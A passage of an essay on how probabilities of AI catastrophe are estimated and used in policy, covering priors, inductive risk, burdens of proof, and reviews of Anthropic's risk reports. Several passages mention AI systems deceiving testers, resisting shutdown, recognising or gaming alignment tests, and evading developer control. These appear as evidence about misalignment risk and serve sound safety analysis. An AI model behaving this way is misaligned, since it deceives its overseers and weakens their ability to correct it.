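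That claim is too strong. If a model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, it gives only an 8% chance of fifty quiet years and practically no chance of a thousand. (This counts survival as evidence, which some philosophers dispute.) Enough quiet years will count against any model unless its predicted date for the catastrophe keeps moving later. Most arguments for danger predict catastrophe only after AI reaches some level of ability, so quiet years tell us little before then but would tell us a great deal afterwards.

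When evidence can't separate two theories, scientists often prefer the simpler one. A formal version of this rule measures a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves its prior probability for every extra bit. But that length depends on the programming language. Suppose the dangerous theory takes 100 bits in one language and the safe theory takes 110. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the dangerous theory, which gives it a probability of 99.9%. In a language where the lengths are reversed, its probability is 0.1%. A theorem shows that switching languages can't change a theory's length by more than the length of a program that translates between them, but for very different ways of thinking that program may be long.

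The example shows only what could happen, and the essay doesn't establish that real disagreements about AI work this way. It contrasts Yudkowsky, for whom doom is the simple default, with Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But according to a footnote, Bostrom takes the probability of doom as an input and tries values from 1% to 99%, so he isn't offering a rival estimate. Informal simplicity doesn't pick a starting point either, because "societies adapt to new technologies" and "cleverer species displace other species" are about equally simple.

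The essay's argument is weakest where it treats survival as the main evidence. The behavior of AI systems is also evidence about the risk. If training often leaves AI with goals its developers didn't intend, testers should catch systems deceiving them or resisting shutdown more often than if training mostly works. If each such discovery is twice as likely in the dangerous case, ten independent discoveries would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000, enough to raise an estimate from 0.1% to 50%. Real discoveries are weaker evidence than that, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the same cause may explain all ten. Misbehavior in weak systems is also imperfect evidence about strong ones, but it can still shift the estimate.

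The essay anticipates part of this reply by arguing that people can read the same event in opposite ways. If a new AI finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and another that the discovery has alarmed governments enough that they will now regulate. Both can be reasoning correctly. But they would predict different things about what governments do next, so someone who waits a year can learn which was closer.

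The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. The eight-week collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters had looked for something similar, and the researchers expected even its best question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. So the practical part of the essay's complaint holds up for now, because the evidence people expect by 2030 probably won't bring the two sides together, though new evidence could change this.

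The essay also argues that nobody can define the event precisely. No finite stretch of history can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might recover later. This objection applies to definitions that require permanence, but not to the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which was the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### Ranges and sensitivity tables

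If the evidence leaves a wide range of probabilities open, a forecaster can report the range. Höltgen treats such imprecise predictions as a way to represent vague beliefs or a conflict between methods. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the range doesn't always narrow as evidence comes in. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens a range of 0.1–20% to 1–71%. A forecaster who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% can never learn, because however much evidence comes in, some starting points are extreme enough to cancel it.

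A range also gives less guidance about what to do. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe, but would be wasted if no catastrophe was coming. The table shows whether the precaution is worth taking at three probabilities of catastrophe, depending on how many times worse the catastrophe is than a wasted precaution.

| Catastrophe is worse by a factor of | Break-even probability | At 0.1% | At 2% | At 20% |
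|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | No | No | No |
| 20 | 4.8% | No | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top and bottom rows, the answer is the same across the range, so nobody needs to settle on a probability. In the middle rows, the answer depends on where in the range the probability falls, so a person has to narrow the range or adopt a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Cheap precautions against enormous harms tend to fall in the bottom row, while the most disputed policies, such as halting AI development, are expensive and may fall in the middle.

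Tables of this kind fit the approach in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). When nobody can estimate a final probability precisely, it recommends asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures work under a variety of conditions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly suggested writing down a distribution for every input and testing which one changes the result most. Readers can also work backwards from published estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists scenarios with four component probabilities each. The most optimistic scenario it lists for LeCun has one component at 50% and three at 1%, and arrives at about 0.01%. Readers who find a 1% component implausible then know where they disagree with him.

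Someone still has to choose which probability estimates the table's columns cover. Hickman asked Narayanan and Kapoor which range of estimates their recommended policies were supposed to be compatible with, and the range matters because it can change the table's conclusions. The precaution in the top row would no longer be a clear "no" if there were a column for 90%, and the one in the bottom row would no longer be a clear "yes" if there were a column for one in a million. Whether to include those columns depends on which reference classes deserve to be taken seriously, and the rules for choosing classes don't fully settle that.

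## Whether values must enter the estimate

When the evidence doesn't settle which reference class to use, a forecaster who publishes a single number has to decide on some other basis. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether moral values must play a part in choices like this. As the philosopher Audi notes, if scientific method requires moral judgments, people can't use it to decide neutrally between competing moral views. Likewise, an estimate that already contained one side's values couldn't resolve the dispute between people who want to build AI quickly and people who want to restrict it.

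Most of this debate is about whether the choice is a "hidden value judgment" in sense (b), meaning that nobody could justify it without appealing to a preference. The debate has less bearing on whether a preference caused the choice (a) or whether the choice favours one side's policy (c).

### Accepting a hypothesis and reporting a probability

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with what that error would cost. It runs:

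1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the third premise with factory inspection. Suppose tests show that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates is as likely to be sound as a batch of polio vaccine is to be free of active virus. An inspector might reasonably pass the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

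Jeffrey agreed with this but denied the first premise. He pointed out that the vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys. A doctor may want far stronger evidence than a vet, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give both people the probability that the batch is clean and let each apply their own values. He admitted that real science doesn't work this way. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

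AI forecasters mostly do what Jeffrey recommended and give probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 2% hasn't accepted or rejected the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and officials can use the same 2% to judge a cheap reporting rule and an expensive halt to development. Rudner's argument has more force against flat claims that AI is safe or dangerous. A person who is 98% sure there will be no catastrophe can tell a government that AI is "safe enough" only by judging how much risk is tolerable, which is a value judgment in sense (b).

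Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid value judgments by reporting only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is 2% has accepted the hypothesis that 2% is the right degree of confidence, and so has decided that the grounds for it were strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about degrees of confidence.

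*The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) quotes an argument from the philosopher Isaac Levi that supports this. Suppose someone is sure that the objective probability of an event is either 40% or 60%, and thinks the two equally likely. Their degree of belief in the event is then 50%. If holding that degree of belief meant accepting that the objective probability is 50%, they would have accepted something they are certain is false. In the same way, a forecaster torn equally between a class that implies 0.1% and one that implies 20% can report 10% without accepting that any class implies 10%.

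One of Jeffrey's own footnotes raises a harder problem for him. Getting a probability from evidence requires a rule for how strongly evidence supports hypotheses. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied such rules, described choosing one as a practical decision. Choosing a rule amounts to choosing a prior, so Jeffrey's scientist has to make this decision before having any probability to report. Jeffrey's advice doesn't help with the decision, though it need not be a moral one, since someone might pick a rule because it is simple or easy to calculate with.

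### Choices made earlier in an inquiry

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to choices of this earlier kind, using research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in 1978 in which they gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times and reported different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third review, in 1990, in which seven pathologists resorted to majority voting. Pathologists will exaggerate the danger if they count every borderline growth as cancer and understate it if they count none. Hiding which rats had received dioxin couldn't fully solve this, because the higher doses caused liver damage that was visible on the slides.

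Scientists then had to decide whether there is a dose below which dioxin is harmless. Toxicologists usually assume that every poison has such a threshold. Radiation has none, because damage to a single cell can start a cancer. Dioxin fits neither pattern neatly, since it seems to promote cancers that something else has started. The 50 rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, but so small a group could miss a real risk. If that dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, there would still be a 61% chance that it gave cancer to none of the 50. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

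This was in effect a choice of reference class. Scientists had to group dioxin with ordinary poisons or with radiation, much as AI forecasters have to group AI with inventions or with newly capable species. In both cases the choice comes before the probability estimate, so telling experts to "just report the probability" doesn't settle it. Douglas argued that scientists who can foresee the harm an error would do must weigh that harm when they choose. Wrongly assuming a threshold would endanger public health, while wrongly assuming there was none would burden industry with needless rules. Douglas thought that excusing scientists from weighing these consequences would amount to saying they aren't morally responsible for what they do as scientists.

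Douglas argued that values should affect only how much evidence we demand, given how harmful each kind of error would be. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is never a reason to believe that it is, and values hardly matter when the chance of error is tiny.

The argument is strong when someone must adopt one assumption and the people who use the result will never see the alternative. In that case it supports (b), because the evidence leaves both assumptions open and either choice has foreseeable victims. It doesn't support (a), since a toxicologist may assume a threshold out of habit. Often, though, nobody has to adopt a single assumption. A toxicologist can publish both curves. An AI forecaster who gives 10% of the weight to a class that implies 20%, and the rest to one that implies 0.1%, gets about 2% without accepting either class. The weights still need a justification, and no epistemic rule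 for choosing a class determines them exactly. But the lack of a decisive epistemic reason to choose 10% over 15% doesn't show that the reason has to be moral.

### Hedging the claim

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended value-free science with broader advice than Jeffrey's. He thought scientists could weaken an uncertain finding until it was beyond reasonable doubt, without putting a probability on it. They could give a range, say what follows if a disputed assumption is true, or report only that an outcome is possible. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. On his reading of its guidance, authors who can't agree on a range for a quantity should try to give its order of magnitude instead.

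A forecaster who followed this advice for AI could report that no invention has caused human extinction so far. They could then explain how pooling reference classes limits both very low and very high estimates. For example, an average below 0.1% requires giving less than 0.5% of the weight to a class that implies a 20% risk. They could add that the right weight depends partly on whether people could correct a powerful AI system that went wrong, which nobody yet knows.

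A sceptic and a worried forecaster could both agree with this statement, whatever they think of regulation. Readers can also learn from it what they would have to believe to hold a very low or very high estimate.

One objection is that "beyond reasonable doubt" is itself a threshold. Criminal courts use a demanding one partly because of the moral view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Betz's defenders can answer that some claims are so secure that no sensible view about how bad different errors are would lead anyone to reject them. This seems right for the hedged statement above, which is mostly arithmetic, but the same defence wouldn't work for a bare estimate of 2%.

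Hedging also makes an estimate less informative. "The risk is between 0 and 100%" can't be wrong, but it is useless. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) argues that every judgment of fact balances the wish to believe truths against the wish to avoid errors. Both wishes are epistemic, but he thinks epistemology can't determine how much each should count. A forecaster who hedges until nobody could object has put nearly all the weight on avoiding error. That may be the right policy for an official panel, but somebody still has to choose it.

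### From a belief to a number on a form

A forecaster with a well-considered belief may still have trouble reporting it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which advisers must communicate their results. She also strengthens his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is between 1% and 10% and has no reason to favour any figure in that range. The forecaster must report a single number and knows that the government will act if it is above 4%. Reporting 3% or 6% would be equally honest, but only 6% would lead to action. Always reporting the middle of the range would not solve the problem, because the arithmetic mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%, so the choice of mean decides whether the government acts.

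Steele's conclusion is hard to avoid for forms like this one, because the forecaster's belief doesn't determine which number to report and the forecaster can foresee the effects of reporting each one. The remedy is to change the form so that it accepts a range, which greatly weakens the argument. But most published estimates of AI risk come from surveys that ask for a single figure, and the college graduates' two sets of answers showed how much a survey's format and examples can matter. The designers of such a survey may influence its results more than the respondents' values do.

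### Values that may be nobody's

Magnus argues that the values in an estimate need not belong to the person who makes it. A student may treat a result as significant when its p-value is below 0.05 because that is what the course taught. The cut-off strikes a balance between false alarms and missed effects, but the student doesn't know this, so the balance can't reflect the student's values. A hospital technician who follows standard procedures for blood tests is in the same position. A committee may have chosen the trade-off, or scientists may have settled it decades ago, a case Magnus calls "value inertia". If someone set the procedure in a hurry, it may reflect no one's values.

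Forecasters inherit much of what shapes an AI estimate in this way, including the year 2100 as a deadline, the death of a tenth of humanity as the threshold for a catastrophe, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) as a standard prior for events that have never happened. Each of these can change the estimate substantially. A forecaster who adopts them without thinking has not inserted their politics into the estimate, even if the result suits one side. So an estimate can be open to complaint (c) but not to complaint (a).

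Personal stakes sometimes affect what scientists believe, but they don't always mislead them. Magnus gives the example of Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most of his colleagues blamed excess acid, and the evidence was unclear. Marshall's research funding was running out and he needed a breakthrough, which in Magnus's view made him more willing than his colleagues to see promise in the idea. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Accusation (a) would have been partly true of Marshall, even though he was right about the ulcers.

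### Preferences about accuracy

Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so without making moral judgments. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he tentatively concluded that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it. If so, the standard for acceptance can depend on the aims of inquiry instead of on practical results. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for instance, required a signal so strong that background events alone would produce it only about once in 3.5 million tries. They had reasons for this caution unrelated to public safety, including the research that would be wasted if other physicists built on a false discovery.

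Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes the rule Levi later proposed. An inquirer lists the possible answers to a question and weighs the goal of having a true answer against the goal of having an informative one. The balance between them gives an "index of boldness", *b*, between 0 and 1. With *k* possible answers, the inquirer rejects every answer whose probability is below *b*/*k* and accepts that one of the others is true.

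Suppose someone gives extinction from AI a probability of 2%, a lesser catastrophe 8%, and no catastrophe 90%. With a boldness of 0.3, the cut-off is 10%, so they accept that there will be no catastrophe. With a boldness of 0.1, the cut-off is 3.3%, so they rule out only extinction. With a boldness of 0.03, they rule out nothing. Three people who agree on every probability can therefore differ about what to believe without having any moral disagreement.

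This weakens Rudner's third premise, at least for beliefs that nobody is about to act on. It doesn't help with reference classes, because the rule requires the probabilities as inputs.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied a similar idea to the choice of a prior. He treats holding a prior as a gamble on accuracy. A confident prior scores very well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong, while a prior near 50% avoids large errors but is not very informative. In his view, the priors a person can rationally hold depend on their attitude to this epistemic risk, so two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

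In a simplified version, the penalty for a probability is its Brier score, counting the outcome as 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prior of 2% has a penalty of 0.0004 if there is no catastrophe and 0.96 if there is. A prior of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 either way. Someone who cares only about the worst case will choose 50%. For someone who gives the best case 80% of the weight and the worst case 20%, a prior of 20% has the lowest weighted penalty. If the best case gets 98% of the weight, a prior of 2% has the lowest weighted penalty.

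But 80% does exactly as well as 20% in this calculation, and 98% as well as 2%. The attitude determines how far a prior should be from the middle but not in which direction, so anyone who uses it to defend 2% against 98% needs a further reason. The result also depends on how the person divides the possibilities. If they distinguish extinction, permanent loss of control and a good future, and care only about the worst case, they will give each a third and so put catastrophe at 67%. Pettigrew's priors are also those a person would hold before having any evidence, whereas every AI forecaster already knows a great deal about technology, animals and people.

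An attitude to epistemic risk is a preference, but it needn't be a moral one. It can apply to whether a distant planet has an even number of moons, where a mistake would harm nobody. A forecaster's caution is probably epistemic if they are equally cautious about moons, elections and AI, and probably not if they become cautious only when boldness would help the side they oppose. Magnus would object that people's enthusiasm and caution always vary with how much they care about a subject, so the two kinds of preference may be hard to separate in practice. That is a fair warning about actual forecasters, but as Pettigrew describes, a preference about accuracy could still settle a choice that the evidence doesn't, with no politics involved. Showing that the evidence doesn't determine someone's estimate is therefore not enough to show that the estimate contains a political judgment.

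### Counting the stakes twice

Whether or not values must enter an estimate, there is a strong reason not to let the size of the harm affect the probability. A decision-maker will normally multiply the two later, which would count the harm twice.

Suppose a forecaster's degree of belief, or credence, in a catastrophe is 2%, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. If fear of the loss raises the credence to 10%, the expected loss becomes 100 units. This counts the stakes twice, first in raising the probability and again in the multiplication. The result is the same as keeping the credence at 2% and overstating the loss as 5,000 units.

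The opposite fault is to lower a credence because precaution is expensive. A precaution that costs 15 and would certainly prevent the catastrophe is worth taking when the expected loss is 20. If dislike of the expense pushes the credence down to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to 4 and the precaution looks wasteful. This counts the cost twice, first in lowering the probability and again in the comparison with the expected loss.

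| Credence | Expected loss | Precaution costing 15 | Precaution costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, from the evidence | 20 | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 10%, raised out of fear | 100 | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| 0.4%, lowered to avoid the expense | 4 | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

Jeffrey identified a similar fault in two rules for making decisions without probabilities. The "minimax" rule is to choose the option whose greatest risk is smallest. Under fairly weak conditions, following it amounts to assuming that the probabilities are the worst possible ones for the person deciding. "Minimin", his name for the optimistic counterpart, amounts to assuming the best of all possible worlds. Both rules make a person's assumptions about the world depend on what that person likes or dreads. Jeffrey accepted that acting with extreme caution is sometimes wise, but he thought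 nobody had explained when.

The same problem limits how far Douglas's advice should extend to AI. If the forecaster whose weights gave about 2% drops the safer class because missing a catastrophe would be worse than a false alarm, the estimate rises to 20%. A government that multiplies it by a loss of 1,000 then gets an expected loss of 200 instead of about 20. Caution can also build up when several people work on one estimate. If a pathologist, a modeller and a regulator each triple the estimated danger to be safe, the final figure is 27 times too high, and none of them may know it. Douglas would reply that decision-makers never see many of the early choices, so only the scientists can weigh the consequences. In those cases, it is usually better to disclose the choice, because readers can remove a safety margin only if they know about it.

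Stakes can properly affect what people study, how carefully they check their work and how much risk they tolerate. A rule such as the philosopher Huw Price's "big bang, low bar", under which a larger danger needs less evidence before people take it seriously, doesn't count the stakes twice if it doesn't change the probability. Someone who can answer only "release it" or "don't release it" must consider the stakes, because nobody will do so afterwards.

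The objection shows that the stakes shouldn't affect a probability, but not that anyone who reports a high or low number has let them, so it establishes none of the three accusations by itself. It does suggest that forecasters can look for evidence of (a) by asking themselves whether their number would change if preventing the catastrophe cost nothing, or if the catastrophe were a tenth as bad but just as likely. A sceptic whose estimate would rise if precautions were free has let their cost affect the probability, and a worried forecaster whose estimate would fall if fewer people stood to die has let the death toll affect it.

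## Burdens of proof in decisions about AI

A government can treat AI systems as dangerous until their makers show otherwise, even if it thinks most are safe. This default is explicitly a rule for what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. A government can reasonably choose such a rule based on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When a precaution is worth taking

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm it removes is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would avert:

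Δp > C / L

Here Δp is how much the precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe, C is the cost of the precaution, incurred whether or not a catastrophe was coming, and L is the loss if one happens. The rule compares the expected loss prevented, Δp × L, with C. Reichenbach's trip to the station is the special case in which going removes the whole risk.

A high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify a precaution. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks a licensing law would lower it only to 19.9% has less reason to support the law than someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks the law would halve it.

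Two people can also agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both see a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. Both think that delaying the most capable systems by a year would cut this to 1.8%, which would save 1.6 million lives on average. But the delay would also hold back medical advances, and one of them thinks this would cause 200,000 deaths. That makes C/L 0.025%, which is less than the 0.2 percentage points of risk removed, so this person supports the delay. The other expects AI to prevent about one in fifteen of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would then cause 4 million deaths, making C/L 0.5%, so this person thinks it would do more harm than good. More evidence about the dangers of AI might not help them agree, because they disagree about how many lives its medical advances would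 save.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Scientists often build a burden of proof into their tests by choosing a null hypothesis, a claim they keep unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. The null hypothesis is usually that something has no effect, and researchers usually reject it if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. If the null hypothesis is that an AI system is safe, wrongly rejecting it is a false alarm and wrongly keeping it means missing a danger. With a fixed amount of data, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

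*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes Douglas on how institutions choose between false alarms and misses. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts accept more wrongful acquittals so that they convict as few innocent people as possible.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps novices with a laboratory task that someone making a biological weapon would have to master. Without the chatbot, 20% of novices succeed. The researchers think there is a 10% chance that the chatbot raises this to 40%, and a 90% chance that it makes no difference. They run a trial and find no statistically significant difference. The table gives approximate figures for trials of three sizes.

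| People in each group | Chance of missing a real doubling | Probability of a doubling after this result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 0.08% |

The researchers could truthfully report "no evidence of danger" after any of these trials. Only the two larger trials would provide much evidence of safety, because only those would probably have detected the danger if it existed. If the researchers ran no trial, they would also have no evidence of danger, and the probability would stay at 10%.

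When the data are weak, the choice of null hypothesis decides the outcome. Suppose six of 30 people succeed without the chatbot and eight of 30 succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +28 percentage points, which includes both no effect and the 20-point rise that would double the success rate. A company that assumes the chatbot is harmless can therefore keep its assumption, and so can a regulator who assumes a doubling.

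METR (2026), which tests AI for dangerous abilities, found a small case of this confusion in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In summarising a survey about its internal use of the models, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was too small, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed in the end because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is also an absence of evidence, but it is more informative than the missing answer because people would probably have noticed and talked about such automation.

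### Big bang, low bar

Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harms AI was already causing. He thought the editors had overlooked a basic principle of safety, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it.

He illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that the cold made launching too dangerous. NASA officials said they were appalled by the warning, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed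 afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price concludes that the two sides of the argument about AI have unequal burdens of proof. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be so harmful, he argues, that even experts must be extremely sure before they set it aside. The formula supports him up to a point, because a larger L lowers the threshold C/L, but a larger L does not change the probability of the disaster. An expert who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 may be exactly right and still be wrong to ignore it. Price also asks whether dismissive experts have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken. Doing so could raise their estimates, but for the reason Ord and colleagues gave, not because of how bad the disaster would be.

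The slogan leaves out the cost of the precaution. Taking a risk seriously by funding research and listening to warnings costs little, so the bar for it should be very low. Halting AI development would cost far more, so the bar for that is higher, even though the potential catastrophe is the same. Price's suggested safety standard has a similar gap. He offers the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines can meet that standard at a price passengers will pay. Nobody knows what it would cost to make AI that safe, or whether one flight should be compared to one new model or to a century of using such models.

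One objection is that a low enough bar would forbid everything. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens some enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet, and however little you believe the threat, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to outweigh your doubts. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but gives two answers. The first is that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, which gives them a reason to dismiss the mugger. The second is that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

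The first answer is weaker for AI than for the shuttle, as Price partly concedes, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that people fear most. The second works for anyone who accepts even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, but it won't persuade someone who thinks all such figures are guesses. A further answer is that the formula requires a precaution to reduce the risk, and nobody has any reason to think that paying the mugger makes the harm less likely. The same requirement limits Price's argument. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, then Δp is negative, and a worse potential catastrophe strengthens the case against restrictions.

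### The burden on those who would restrict AI

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on governments that base policy on forecasts of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike a person betting on a horse race, a government that uses its power over people owes them an explanation, so it needs a forecast whose basis it can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using these forecasts.

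Narayanan and Kapoor think a government's explanation for a policy matters most when the policy imposes large losses that fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would bear the loss, and the government would have to tell them that the reason was a speculative future risk. For milder measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether the forecast satisfies every reasonable person. Like Price, they vary the burden of proof, but they raise it for more restrictive policies, whereas Price lowers it for larger disasters.

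Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the formula for the same reason. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and they think it would be very unwise to take such measures based on a number with no method behind it. Some people also count all the distant future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss, L, so large that AI risk outranks everything else at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

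The main difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is that reasonable people can also reject the opposite belief, that the danger is small. A state that allows a company to build something that might kill its citizens exposes them to that danger on an equally controversial assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state is more responsible for what it forces people to do than for what it allows. But liberal states don't apply that distinction to every product. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe and effective, and if the regulator isn't satisfied, patients who disagree still can't buy it.

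Medicine also shows why the harms of delay are easy to underrate. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, there are victims and a scandal, but when it delays a good one, most of the patients who die in the meantime never learn that the drug could have saved them. The same would be true of delaying AI that would have sped up medical research. Defenders of a delay can argue that society can make up for lost time but can't recover from extinction. That is a strong point for society as a whole, but it doesn't help the people who die waiting, and their deaths should be counted in C.

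### Company policy

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Company policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule the ability out, as it had been able to do for its previous models.

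In this case, Anthropic had to prove that its own model fell below the threshold for extra safeguards. If the evidence was inconclusive, the company applied the safeguards and still sold the model. The safeguards were tighter security against theft of the model and filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons. Their burden was small compared with the harm of a biological attack, so it made sense to set a low bar for requiring them. The weakness is that Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

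A company finds it harder to accept this burden when failing to meet it means stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

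### Outside review

Anthropic has also tried to make a positive case for safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026, the case had grown to eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One was that a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected its behaviour generally and that the company had failed to notice. Anthropic listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed.

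METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These judgments are compatible because a weak system may be unable to do catastrophic harm whatever its goals, but this reassurance lasts only while models' abilities remain limited.

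In this arrangement, the company has to make the case and the reviewer judges whether it succeeded. A failed case has no automatic consequence, because METR can't stop anyone from using a model. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, but outsiders could check less of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said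 it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of examining that evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet properly assess whether a powerful AI system is safe. There are no settled methods for measuring whether such a system might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it just learned to game them in training. If Cotra is right, a law requiring proof of safety before release would for now block the most capable models, while one requiring proof of danger to stop a release would let nearly all of them through.

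### Law

An AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, was of the second kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model.

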